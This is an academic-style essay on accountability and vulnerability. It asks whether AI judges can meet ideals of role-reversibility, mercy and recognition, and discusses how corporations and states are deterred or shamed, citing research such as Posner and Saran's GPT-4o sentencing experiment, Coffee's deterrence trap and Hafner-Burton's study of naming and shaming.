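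If the same minister is unlikely to be found out, fear and shame may not affect what she does, even though she is just as capable of feeling them. The same can be true of an official who acts openly, if his superiors praise him for stopping payments quickly. He has no reason to fear them over the families who lose money, and their approval protects him from shame. Longer prison sentences would not help much in either case. Someone would have to find out what these officials did and object, and they would have to care about that person's objection.

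Fear becomes dangerous when a ruler can no longer avoid what he fears by stopping his abuses. An ordinary offender may run or fight, but a ruler can order others to fight for him. Shame has a similar effect on a person who sees no way to regain anyone's respect and has subordinates or a minority to blame. Marcos gave up power in 1986 and flew to Hawaii, where he escaped prison for what he had done at home. His victims had good reason to resent that, but if he had expected to be arrested on landing, he would have had more reason to stay in Manila and order his soldiers to fire on the crowds.

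## Must those who judge others be open to judgment themselves?

A judge risks almost nothing by sending someone to prison. Most legal systems protect judges from dismissal over unpopular rulings and from lawsuits by the people they sentence, because a frightened judge might favour whichever party could hurt her more. A judge's power must therefore be legitimate for some reason other than her fear of reprisal. According to the reciprocity claim, she may apply the law to other people because another judge could apply it to her.

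Suppose a jury has convicted Anna, a care worker, of fraud because she kept claiming a single-parent benefit for two years after her partner moved in. The sentencing guidelines recommend nine months in prison, though the court may suspend the sentence. Anna nurses her father, who is dying at home. An experienced judge would send her to prison for nine months, and so would a program that the court service has tested on thousands of past cases. If the program sentences her, does she have a complaint she would not have had against the judge?

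### Judgment as self-rule

People who want to keep human judges often argue that humans notice mistakes that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, found this plausible at the time but expected the argument to "wear thin" as the technology improved.

It has weakened since. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided an appeal based on a real case from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding atrocities by supporting the army that committed them, and the main question on appeal was whether a conviction required that he had directed his support specifically at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction and others one that favoured overturning it, but this made no statistically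 significant difference to their decisions. Posner and Saran gave the same materials, with the longest documents summarised, to OpenAI's GPT-4o a hundred times. It was 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent favoured the defendant. Three of the judges gave written reasons that contradicted their decisions, which GPT-4o never did.

The judges had only an hour, and the law did not require them to follow the precedent, so the experiment does not show that GPT-4o was the better judge. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and it would be risky to defend human judges only on the grounds that they apply the law more accurately.

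Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's own argument would hold even if machines always judged better than people. They say that the citizens of a democracy share responsibility for what its courts decide, rather than awaiting verdicts as people once awaited an oracle. The judge should therefore be able to tell Anna that we have all agreed to live within these limits, and that she happens to be the one who must answer for breaking them. Anna should be able to say that the courts belong to people like her, and that someone else happens to be on the bench. Both statements are true only if the two of them could have changed places, a condition Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call role-reversibility. They write, in a passage quoted in Frank Pasquale's Jotwell review of the article, that those who exercise judgment should be "vulnerable, reciprocally, to its processes and effects".

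The program could choose the right sentence every time and still be unable to tell Anna truthfully what the judge can tell her. Pasquale sees a similar gap in American law. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case about a man who lost his disability benefits, courts decide how much of a hearing someone is due by weighing the interest at stake, the risk of error and the cost to the government. Pasquale complains that courts applying this test have often ignored how a shortened procedure affects the claimant's dignity. If only those three factors count, a sufficiently accurate machine could justify giving people almost no hearing.

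Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also think that people who could change places take judgment more seriously, because the judge can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God". This psychological prediction could be wrong, but they hold that role-reversibility has intrinsic value even if it doesn't make judgments more accurate.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors come from the general public, decide a case and go home, and any of them could be a defendant the following year. They argue that because jurors respond to a trial as human beings rather than as officials, the legal system acknowledges what a conviction does to the defendant, even if a professional judge would have reached the same verdict. Their argument does not depend on jurors knowing right from wrong better than officials do, and they accept that role-reversibility was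 not the historical reason for having juries.

The example applies better to Anna's verdict than to her sentence. In England and most of the United States, juries in ordinary cases decide only whether the defendant is guilty, and a judge then chooses the punishment. Sentencing leaves the most to discretion, and the judge is probably the person in the courtroom whose life is least like Anna's.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that a legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors when it has robot defendants. It is not obvious what would count as a robot defendant. A legislature could pass a law allowing prosecutors to charge a program and courts to delete it. The program would then be a possible defendant, but Anna would hardly feel that her complaint had been met. Pasquale takes the article to require more. In his view, the problem with a robot judge is that it cannot experience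 punishment as a human would.

### What changing places is for

When two children share a cake, the one who cuts it should choose her slice last, since otherwise she might cut herself a large one. This rule would be unnecessary for a machine that cut equal slices and did not eat cake. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies similarly to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson. He regards role-reversibility as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. Democratic government may need it as long as judges are human, but a society with AI judges might achieve the same ends without it.

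Whether he is right depends on which ends role-reversibility serves. From what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say in its favour, these could be restraint, care, equality or self-rule.

Judges who might face the same penalties as everyone else have a reason not to make them savage. A program may need less restraining because it has no temper and no career to advance. The court service can also cap its sentences and test it on invented defendants before using it on real ones. Being subject to the same penalties does little to make human judges lenient toward Anna anyway, because hardly any judge expects to stand trial for benefit fraud. The greater danger comes from whoever decides how severe the program should be, because a harsh setting affects every defendant in the country rather than only those who come before one judge. Making the people who control the program subject to its sentences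 would do more to keep those sentences restrained than making the program itself subject to them.

Care could mean reading the papers and reaching a conclusion that follows from them, which GPT-4o did at least as well as the judges. It could also mean feeling how serious the decision is. A program without feelings can't do that, but a judge could, even if she and Anna could never have changed places, so role-reversibility is at best an indirect way to get this kind of care.

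Equality gives Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply more support than one might expect. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) start from theories on which people are free and equal when nobody dominates them or ranks above them. They argue that governments come closer to this ideal, and to the rule of law, when automated systems remove the need for officials to use discretion. Anna may well resent having to plead with a richer and better educated person who can send her to prison or let her go home. She would not have to plead with a program, and it could not look down on her. But somebody commissions the program and can change it, and if that person answers to nobody, Anna is under his power even if she never meets him. Automation could preserve equality only if the public controlled the program and the people in charge of it lived under the same law as everyone else.

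Self-rule is the hardest to secure by other means. Citizens already let computers work out their taxes without feeling governed by them, because parliament has fixed the rates and the computer only does the sums. Anna's sentence is not fixed in that way. The guidelines allow the court to suspend it but leave open whether it should, so whoever sentences her has to make that choice. Citizens could vote to let a program make such choices, but they could not foresee the decisions they were voting for.

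Eric Posner, who co-wrote *Judge AI*, made a related point in a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* If a case could go either way, he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". This is a good reason to have a human judge, but it has little to do with whether the judge can suffer. A citizen who feared nothing could still take part in self-rule, explain her decision to the public and argue about it afterwards.

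Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not want AI judges either, and in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) imagines a monster that can predict every judge's ruling word for word from patterns in earlier texts. Suppose it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster can say only that words like these tend to follow certain other words. That might explain the ruling, but it is not even an attempt to justify it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks AI judges would have the same defect however accurate they became, because they too would rely on correlations.

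GPT-4o cited precedent in 99 percent of its opinions, more often than the judges did. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would presumably answer that it had predicted what a justification looks like. A critic could reply that a physicist might in principle predict a human judge's words from the particles in her brain, yet we would not conclude that she had no reasons. The way a program was trained does not settle whether it has reasons as well as correlations. If Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right, Anna's complaint is that nobody justified her sentence, and she could make the same complaint against a program that was able to suffer.

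### Whether mercy can be automated

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility facilitates mercy. They claim that a humane legal system needs mercy and that mercy cannot be automated "even in principle". They place their argument in a tradition running from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca.

Mercy in this sense differs from mitigation. If Anna kept claiming the benefit because a violent moneylender was threatening her, she deserves less punishment than the guidelines recommend, and a judge who gives her less is only being just. *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), UConn School of Law's summary of a later lecture by Brennan-Marquez, explains that justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. Suspending Anna's sentence so that she can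 nurse her father would be merciful, because his illness does not make her fraud any less serious.

Even so, the fact that software follows rules is not enough to show that it cannot be merciful. If a program suspended the sentence of everyone with a dying parent, such people would have a claim to suspension, and granting it would be a matter of justice. But the same would be true of a judge who treated them consistently. Modern programs also don't need written rules, since they can learn from examples and respond to details that no guideline mentions. A program could even release one prisoner in a hundred at random, which would be undeserved and hard to explain by legal rules, but nobody would call that merciful.

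The lottery lacks a motive. Mercy seems to require someone who could insist on the punishment but gives it up for the offender's sake. So the claim that nobody can automate mercy depends on whether a program could do anything for a person's sake, which is close to asking whether it could act for moral reasons at all. Véliz would say it could not, but her argument is disputed, and Henderson and Brennan-Marquez need it to hold for every possible machine. The lecture summary makes the more cautious claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice.

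It is also uncertain whether judges must be able to change places with the people they judge in order to be merciful. Seneca wrote his treatise on mercy for the emperor Nero, who answered to no court, and one of his definitions of mercy is the leniency of a superior towards an inferior. The presidents and monarchs who grant pardons today are also among the people least likely to need one. But Seneca also reminded Nero that we have all done wrong. If mercy comes from that thought, a judge must know that she is fallible but may not need to be liable to punishment.

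Posner and Saran's experiment offers some evidence that sympathy for a defendant affects judges' rulings. In half of the cases, the defendant was a Croat who regretted the violence and had worked for reconciliation after the war, and in the other half he was a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. These differences were legally irrelevant to the appeal, but the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unsympathetic defendant's conviction. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, but only about 40 percent of the judges did.

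Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Sympathy still made no significant difference to its decisions. Its opinions mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but treated it as outweighed by his crimes. Tests on many other language models largely confirmed the original GPT-4o results. These results fit the prediction that mercy is hard to automate, but the case was an appeal against conviction, where ignoring sympathy was legally correct. GPT-4o might behave differently in a sentencing case such as Anna's, where the law allows leniency.

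The experiment gives less support to the idea that vulnerability produces mercy. Ninety-one law students also decided the case, and sympathy swayed them no more than it swayed GPT-4o. The students were as vulnerable to prison, poverty and disgrace as the judges, and probably more so. Vulnerability alone therefore does not explain the judges' leniency, which may have come from experience or the confidence of secure office.

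None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and a higher court cannot review a motive that a judge leaves out. Because the two defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse, we cannot tell from the experiment whether the judges were merciful to a repentant man or biased against a Serb. Anna might get a suspended sentence because the judge's own father died at home, while a defendant with an equally sad story and a less familiar accent might go to prison.

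Some legal theorists object to mercy in the courts. Gray (2024), in *Mercy in Context*, quotes Jeffrie Murphy, who calls it a vice, "a product of morally dangerous sentimentality", and Dan Markel, who argues that mercy to an offender undermines fair dealing with both victim and offender. Gray also names several defenders of mercy, including Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez have to side with the defenders, because if mercy has no place in sentencing, a program's inability to show it is not a flaw.

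### The weight of a correct decision

Susienka thinks Anna could have been wronged even if nine months is the right sentence and mercy would be a mistake. Judges have duties to the particular defendants in front of them, as doctors do to their patients, and reaching the right answer is not enough to fulfil those duties. Someone must also take moral responsibility for the sentence by endorsing it. A clerk who reads out the program's sentence does not endorse it, because he only reports a result.

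Susienka bases this duty on recognition respect. She considers the objection that a program which sentenced everyone would at least treat everyone as equals. She replies that it would treat everyone the same, but no one would have recognised Anna as an equal in a vulnerable position. Her other main premise is that shared vulnerability helps people make moral judgments and communicate this recognition sincerely. She writes that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold".

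Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask whether the judge lives under the law she applies to Anna, whereas Susienka asks whether the judge takes in what nine months will mean for Anna and her father. A bored juror would satisfy the condition about changing places but fail Susienka's. A visiting judge with complete immunity from local law might satisfy Susienka's but fail the one about changing places.

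In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) describes the judge's task as moral perception, an idea taken from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. It is the skill of seeing others as people with rich inner lives and responding to them accordingly. A parent who feels a child shiver and reaches for a coat uses this skill without having to infer anything. Van Grunsven combines Murdoch with enactivism, the theory that living beings perceive the world in terms of what matters to them because they have to respond to it to survive. If that is right, perception depends partly on vulnerability, and a program with nothing at stake might classify Anna correctly without seeing her as a person. But enactivism is contested, and van Grunsven acknowledges that the case for moral perception depends partly on which theory of mind one accepts.

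One objection to Susienka is that AI systems are now agents. She agrees that many of them pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but argues that this is too rudimentary to count as taking responsibility, and that greater autonomy gives no reason to expect self-reflection or recognition. She adds that even if an AI could bear the moral weight of a decision, we would still have to ask whether humans should hand the decision to something that lacks the obligations we have to one another.

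The first part of this answer depends on what AI systems can do, so new evidence could weaken it. The second part does not depend on this, but it makes suffering irrelevant, since it would apply equally to a visitor from another planet who felt everything we feel but had no ties to us. It also needs further defence, because a judge acquires her special duties to Anna by being appointed to the case, and it is not obvious why a program capable of bearing moral weight could not acquire such duties in the same way.

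Susienka also objects that a program would judge defendants by statistics about people who resemble them in certain respects, when each defendant deserves a judgment about her own case. But experienced judges also rely on what they have learned from similar defendants. A program that had processed every page of Anna's file might have more information about her than a judge with thirty other sentences to pass that day. The objection is stronger against crude risk scores based on postcodes than against software that can use a person's whole life story.

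Susienka concludes that people should have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, leaving aside whether any existing law grants it. The public should decide how far the right extends, but she expects it to cover decisions about liberty, health and relationships. She would let a society decide that AI is its best option, for instance when the alternative is a long delay, provided that the society is honest about what it gives up. She would also let a defendant who has experienced a pattern of biased treatment in the courts have an AI judge if the defendant prefers one.

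This second exception is in tension with the rest of her argument. She also thinks that people who hand over such decisions damage their own dignity, because they lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society. A judge who must personally send Anna to prison may start to wonder whether the law is too harsh, and a society without such judges may stop asking that question. Anna can give up her own claim to recognition, but she cannot accept this wider loss on everyone else's behalf. Anna's choice may also not be free. If she were in custody and had to choose between a hearing before a human judge in five months and a decision from the program tomorrow, she would probably choose the program, whatever she thought about dignity.

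### Judges who will never stand in the dock

All of these arguments assume that human judges are open to the kind of judgment they pass on others, but in practice many may not be. The judge who sentences Anna has a high salary, a secure job and a good pension, and will never need a benefit for single parents. Anatole France joked that the law, in its majestic equality, forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The law against benefit fraud likewise applies to the judge, who has no need to break it.

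Judges are sometimes not even formally liable under the law they apply. In English law only a mother can commit infanticide, so a male judge who sentences a woman for it could never have been in her position. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that role-reversibility concerns the law as a whole, and that the judge is subject to many other criminal laws.

Immigration cases are harder for role-reversibility to accommodate. Judges are normally citizens, and states do not ordinarily deport their own citizens, so the judge and the asylum seeker could not change places under any part of the law being applied. Who the judge is also matters a great deal in these cases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on human and automated judgment, reports studies that found extreme variation between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even though courts had assigned the cases at random.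 It also reports evidence consistent with judges being biased against people outside their own group. Role-reversibility therefore either condemns most deportation hearings or protects only citizens, leaving out some of the people who most need protection from their judges.

One response is to require felt exposure, meaning that judges must be able to imagine undergoing the punishment and dread it. Pasquale comes close to this when he says that people are owed a chance to plead with someone who can understand "on a visceral level" the boredom and violence of prison, or the need that follows the loss of benefits. The requirement would rule out a program that felt nothing. It would also disqualify some human judges and put many others in doubt, since someone who has always been rich may have only a vague idea of what losing benefits is like. Nobody tests judges for this understanding before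 appointing them, but that is only weak evidence that it is unnecessary, because until recently every candidate was human and people could assume they had some of it.

Suppose a brain injury has left a judge unable to feel fear or shame, though she reasons as well as before. She remains liable to the same law as Anna, and a court could imprison her for breaking it, but she would not mind. If her formal liability is enough to make her a legitimate judge, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson need another reason to reject a program that prosecutors could charge and courts could delete. The best one is that the judge, unlike the program, is a citizen, so she belongs to the public that makes the law and is responsible for it. That preserves their argument about self-rule, but bases it on membership in that public instead of vulnerability.

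It might still matter whether citizens in general can feel the threat of punishment. If most people dreaded prison, they would have a reason to vote for bearable prisons and sensible sentences, and an unfeeling judge or a program that applied those laws faithfully would pass on some of the benefit. The benefit is smallest where the law leaves the decision open, as when the court chooses whether to suspend Anna's sentence. The voters' fears do not settle that decision, so the judge's own feelings, or lack of them, can make more difference.

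Susienka cannot accept the injured judge as easily. On her account, a judge who is unmoved by Anna's sentence fails Anna in much the same way as the program would, and so does a healthy judge who has passed so many sentences that she no longer thinks about them. Van Grunsven points out that people often fail to see others fully, and that disabled people, Black people, women and trans people are among those less reliably seen. A right to a human decision therefore gives Anna only a chance of recognition, and that chance may be smallest for the defendants who have most often been denied recognition.

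A defender can reply that a small chance is better than none, and that a judge who has stopped noticing defendants can learn to notice them again. This is fair if the judge and the program would give the same sentence. But if the judge would add three months because of Anna's accent, Anna would give up three months with her dying father for a chance that the judge would feel sorry about it.

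## How are corporations and states held to account when they cannot feel?

Even human judges who have stopped caring about the people they sentence have feelings that a defendant might reach, but a company has none, unless we count those of the people in it. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, is said to have asked how anyone could expect a corporation to have a conscience when it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981), a classic study of why companies are hard to punish, takes this remark as its starting point. Church courts excommunicated corporations until the thirteenth century, when Pope Innocent IV forbade it because a corporation had no soul to lose.

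Governments regularly fine, restrict and close companies, and states put pressure on one another. If these measures work, the capacity to suffer may not be necessary for accountability. But companies and states consist of people who can suffer, so the measures may work only by hurting those people.

### The deterrence trap

Coffee begins with the simplest theory of deterrence, which probably fits companies better than it fits burglars, since companies employ people to calculate expected gains and losses. Let *G* be the gain from an offence, *p* the chance that the authorities catch and convict the company, and *F* the fine. The company expects to lose *pF*, so the fine deters it only if

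*pF* > *G*, or in other words *F* > *G*/*p*.

But a court cannot collect more than the company has. If the company's total wealth is *W*, then *F* cannot usefully exceed *W*, and no fine will deter the company unless

*p* > *G*/*W*.

A company may have too little money for any fine to deter it, a problem Coffee calls the deterrence trap. Suppose an offence would earn a company 1 million dollars and the authorities catch one offender in ten. The fine must exceed 10 million dollars to deter it. If the company is worth only 6 million, its expected loss is at most 600,000 dollars, so it still expects to come out 400,000 ahead. Raising the fine to 50 million would not change this, because the company cannot pay more than it has. A fine can deter this company only if the chance of catching it rises above one in six.

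Lawyers call a person or company with too little to lose "judgment-proof". A court can still threaten a penniless person with prison when a fine won't work, but it can't imprison a company. Letting the company pay in instalments does not help much, because a delayed fine costs less and banks are reluctant to lend to a newly convicted company.

Coffee thought that even large companies might be unable to pay a fine big enough to deter them, because most corporate crimes are easy to hide. The customers of a price-fixing cartel may never learn that they paid too much, and people who use a toxic product may not know it is harming them. If a company stands to gain $10 million from an offence and the chance of conviction is below 10 percent, a fine has to exceed $100 million to deter it, which few companies could have paid in 1981. The largest companies can now pay billions, so the problem is probably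 most serious for small ones.

The derivation assumes only that the company avoids offences on which it expects to lose money, not that it feels anything. If the same company had 20 million dollars, it would have enough to lose, and the threat of a fine could deter it even if nothing in it minded paying. Feeling might make a difference near the limit. A shopkeeper who owned the 6-million-dollar business outright might obey the law because he dreaded ruin and gave it more weight than its expected cost in money. Shareholders who have spread their money over fifty companies have less reason to dread the ruin of one, although a board could adopt a cautious policy without dreading anything.

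Coffee's second argument is that companies do not make decisions according to the formula, because the people who break the law on a company's behalf have interests of their own. Head offices often set profit targets and leave middle managers to work out how to meet them. Suppose a crime carries a 40 percent risk of conviction for the company, but obeying the law gives the manager a 50 percent chance of losing his job for missing his target. The crime may attract the manager even if it is a terrible risk for the company, since a conviction would hurt him only indirectly.

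Ford engineers tampered with cars during federal emissions tests, and Ford later paid 7 million dollars in civil and criminal penalties. Coffee doubts that senior managers approved, even tacitly, because the tampering could not have gone undiscovered for long. He also reports that a chemical company dumped mercury in the Niagara River, apparently because a plant manager feared that the cost of complying with the law would lead the company to close his ageing plant. This ordinary human vulnerability seems to have caused the offence, and making the manager more afraid of his superiors would have made matters worse.

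A large fine on a company also hurts people who did nothing wrong, often without hurting the person who chose to break the law. Shareholders lose money, workers may lose their jobs and customers may pay higher prices. Coffee calls this the overspill problem and thinks it helps explain why judges hesitate to impose large fines.

### Ways round the trap

Prosecuting a company's officers brings back the threat of prison and the human fears that a company lacks. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse because he had the authority to fix the problem. Coffee recommends prosecuting the company and the individuals together, since the same evidence can be used against both and each has a reason to testify against the other.

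Prosecutors often cannot find the right individual to charge. In getAbstract's interview *The Prosecutor's Role Has Been Minimized*, Coffee says the executives responsible for the financial collapse of 2008 avoided prison mainly because large banks outmatched the prosecutors. Decisions in such banks are so dispersed through the bureaucracy that it is hard to say any one person made them.

Coffee also considers an "equity fine", which a company pays by issuing new shares to a fund for victims. The value of the shares reflects the profits investors expect as well as the company's current cash, so an equity fine can raise the limit that *W* sets on the penalty. It also puts the loss on shareholders, who at least choose the board, and spares the workers.

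Other measures aim at incapacitation, which removes the power to do wrong, whatever the wrongdoer feels. Prison is only one way to do this. A regulator can withdraw the licence a bank needs to take deposits, and a court can dissolve a company. Lawyers have often assumed that incapacitation has no place in corporate punishment because nobody can lock up a company, but the legal scholar William Robert Thomas rejects this in *Incapacitating Criminal Corporations*, whose abstract appears in the blog post *Soulless* (2018).

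In 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred the bank Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its controls. Wells Fargo staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The restriction lasted until 2025. It cost the bank money, so it was partly an ordinary deterrent. But it would have limited how many customers the bank could mistreat even if no one there had cared about the money.

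A court-appointed monitor is an outsider who examines a convicted company's records and procedures for a set period and reports on whether it is complying. In Coffee's formula, a monitor raises the probability of detection (*p*) instead of the fine (*F*), which is useful when a company has too little money to pay a larger fine. A monitor can also find the profit target that led managers to cheat. However, monitors' effectiveness depends on their independence, and the company usually pays them.

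Dissolving a company is certain to stop it, but this penalty also does the most harm to people who weren't responsible. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron, collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. Tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, though most had never worked on Enron's accounts. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to revive the firm. Dissolution also may not stop the people who ran the company, because they can often start another.

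### What reduces corporate crime?

In the early 1980s, Braithwaite and Geis argued in *On Theory and Action for Corporate Crime Control* that public disgrace, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation could all work against companies, even though criminologists had lost faith in them as remedies for ordinary crime. Later evidence for this is weaker than they might have hoped.

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviews published and unpublished studies of how laws, punishments and regulation affect offending by companies and their managers. It reports 25 average effects for different measures and kinds of study. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. None of the averages for punishment alone was significant. In ten studies of companies, the average correlation between punishment and lower offending was 0.083, with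 a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.18.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a narrower analysis by the same researchers, drew on 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, and the results varied with how studies measured it. The variation was large in the 2014 review, where eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large average benefit from regulation, but eighteen that used correlations found a slight effect in the opposite direction, which could have been due to chance.

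Combinations of measures most consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular inspections, education and cooperation with industry, together with other kinds of enforcement. The effects were small, though. In the 2014 review, the average correlation was 0.114 for companies, which accounts for little more than 1 percent of the variation in offending, and 0.096 for individuals. These averages came from only six studies of companies and five of individuals. Where Simpson and colleagues could compare research designs, weaker designs tended to find stronger deterrence, so the true effects may be smaller still.

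CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to research on crime, rates corporate deterrence strategies "Ineffective". This rating is harsher than the evidence justifies, because it is based on the separate results for laws, regulation and punishment and leaves out the combined measures. The studies are also too few and inconsistent to show that these strategies have no effect.

Braithwaite's admiring reply to the meta-analysis, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), called its conclusions credible and argued that research outside it made them more persuasive. For instance, studies have linked workplace inspections to fewer injuries and accidents. The meta-analysis left such studies out because an injury is not a crime, but people want companies to obey safety laws mainly so that fewer workers get hurt.

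The importance of inspections fits the evidence that the certainty of being caught deters individuals more than the severity of the punishment does. But NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* cites research on ordinary crime which found that potential offenders often underestimate their chances of being caught. If managers do the same, a regulator has to publicize its inspections as well as conduct them often. Inspections can work without managers being terrified of inspectors, because an inspection may simply reveal that a machine is dangerous, and the company may then fix it.

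### Bad publicity

Adverse publicity is the nearest thing to shaming a company. For *The Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders* (1983), Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite studied 17 large companies that had been through public scandals, interviewing executives and examining the companies' later performance. Publicity usually did little lasting financial damage. But executives cared a good deal about the company's prestige and their own, and scandals lowered morale and took up executives' time. Many companies reformed their procedures afterwards.

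Publicity could affect the companies even when their customers and investors stayed, which suggests that it worked at least partly because executives disliked belonging to a disgraced company. The case studies cannot show how much of the reform was due to that dislike, because prosecutions and new regulations often accompanied the scandals, and executives have an interest in saying that they learned their lesson. The studies also had no comparison group of similar offenders that escaped publicity.

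Fisse and Braithwaite thought courts should be able to use publicity as a formal punishment. British courts can now order a company convicted of corporate manslaughter to publicise the conviction, the details of the offence and the fine. This overcomes part of the deterrence trap, because even a company with little cash can have a reputation to lose, but it would have little effect on a company that nobody has heard of.

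### Naming and shaming states

Publicity matters even more for states, since no court can dissolve one. Human rights organisations, newspapers and foreign governments "name and shame" states that abuse people, hoping to embarrass those states into stopping.

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first worldwide statistical study of whether publicly shaming governments reduces human rights abuses. It covered 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted Amnesty International reports, articles about human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at political terror (including killings, torture and disappearances) and violations of political rights (including rigged elections and bans on opposition parties) in the following year.

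Governments often improved political rights after criticism, although some of the estimates were too uncertain to establish this. Terror rarely decreased and sometimes increased. Each additional source of criticism was associated with small increases in torture (about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 2) and disappearances (about 0.03).

Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. A government may be able to hold an election or pass a law but unable to control its prison guards. Or it may use violence to cancel out its concessions. In Zimbabwe in 2008, Robert Mugabe held an election, and his supporters beat and tortured members of the opposition until its leader, Morgan Tsvangirai, withdrew.

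Alternatively, critics may speak up when abuses are already getting worse, so the increase would have happened anyway. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this by using facts that predict criticism but not repression, such as how often a country misses votes in the UN General Assembly. She warned that the correction was weak for terror.

Researchers may also be looking for the effect of shaming too late. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* argues that governments that commit abuses despite the threat of criticism have already decided to put up with it, so it is not surprising that they don't change course when it comes. Governments that the threat deterred never appear in the statistics as successes, because they did not commit the abuses. On this view, monitoring works because it makes the threat credible, much as inspections do for companies.

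In research described in OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming*, Amanda Murdie and David Davis found that criticism by human rights organisations does not improve a government's conduct by itself. It can help when the country has its own human rights organisations, or when other states, international bodies or individuals abroad also apply pressure. The effect is greatest when both conditions hold.

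The political scientist Rochelle Terman has studied how relations between states affect whether shaming works. She explained in Public Seminar that criticism from an ally tends to work, because the target values the relationship and finds the criticism more credible. But allies seldom criticise one another, because they value the relationship. Rivals criticise one another constantly but have little influence, because the target has no friendship to protect.

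In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), Terman and Joshua Byun used records of the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members comment on one another's human rights, to show that states choose which violations to condemn partly by how sensitive the topic is for the target. States tend to raise safer topics with friends and more threatening ones with adversaries. The governments with the most influence over a repressive regime may therefore avoid raising the abuses that matter most to it.

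Terman uses Uganda to show how shaming can backfire. In 2009 a legislator proposed severe penalties for homosexuality, including death in some versions of the bill. Western governments condemned the bill and donors suspended aid, but many Ugandans resented the interference, and politicians could win support by defying it. President Museveni seems to have wanted a more moderate solution but came under pressure to support the bill. A court annulled the resulting law on procedural grounds in 2014, and Uganda enacted another in 2023. Before becoming an academic, Terman worked for an organisation concerned with women in Muslim-majority countries, and UChicago News reports that she often found shaming counterproductive in that work too. She develops the argument in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023).

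Snyder (2019) is equally sceptical of shaming, and considers the theory behind it even weaker than the evidence. He argues that when outsiders shame a group, its members tend to get angry and resist. He also notes that shaming has worked poorly in a democracy, citing the outcry over the Trump administration's separation of asylum-seeking parents from their children.

More recent work suggests that publicity can harm victims' advocates, because a government embarrassed abroad can punish whoever supplied the information. In *The Backlash Against Civil Society Participation in International Organizations*, Steinert and Smidt (2025) studied local groups that bring human rights complaints to international bodies. They compared countries, surveyed organisations and analysed media reports, and found that shaming in response to complaints harmed the groups in democracies as well as autocracies.

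A state feels nothing, but in these cases many people feel something on its behalf. Ugandans' anger made foreign criticism less effective. But an ally's criticism can influence a government that feels no shame, if that government wants to keep the alliance. Its reason for responding is closer to the dependence in Gauthier's account of bargaining than to remorse.

### Can a company be responsible in its own right?

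Christian List and Philip Pettit give the best-known defence of corporate responsibility in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that an organisation can hold views that none of its members hold, and that we should therefore treat it as an agent distinct from them. In one of Pettit's examples, workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Suppose there are three workers, and they agree that they should buy the device only if the danger is serious, the device would work and they could bear the cost.

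| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Is the cost bearable? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second worker | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third worker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority answers yes to each of the three questions, but every worker opposes buying the device. If the company followed all the votes, it would contradict itself. To be consistent, it must sometimes override its members. It could, for instance, hold votes only on the three questions and buy the device because of the answers, even though every worker thinks it shouldn't.

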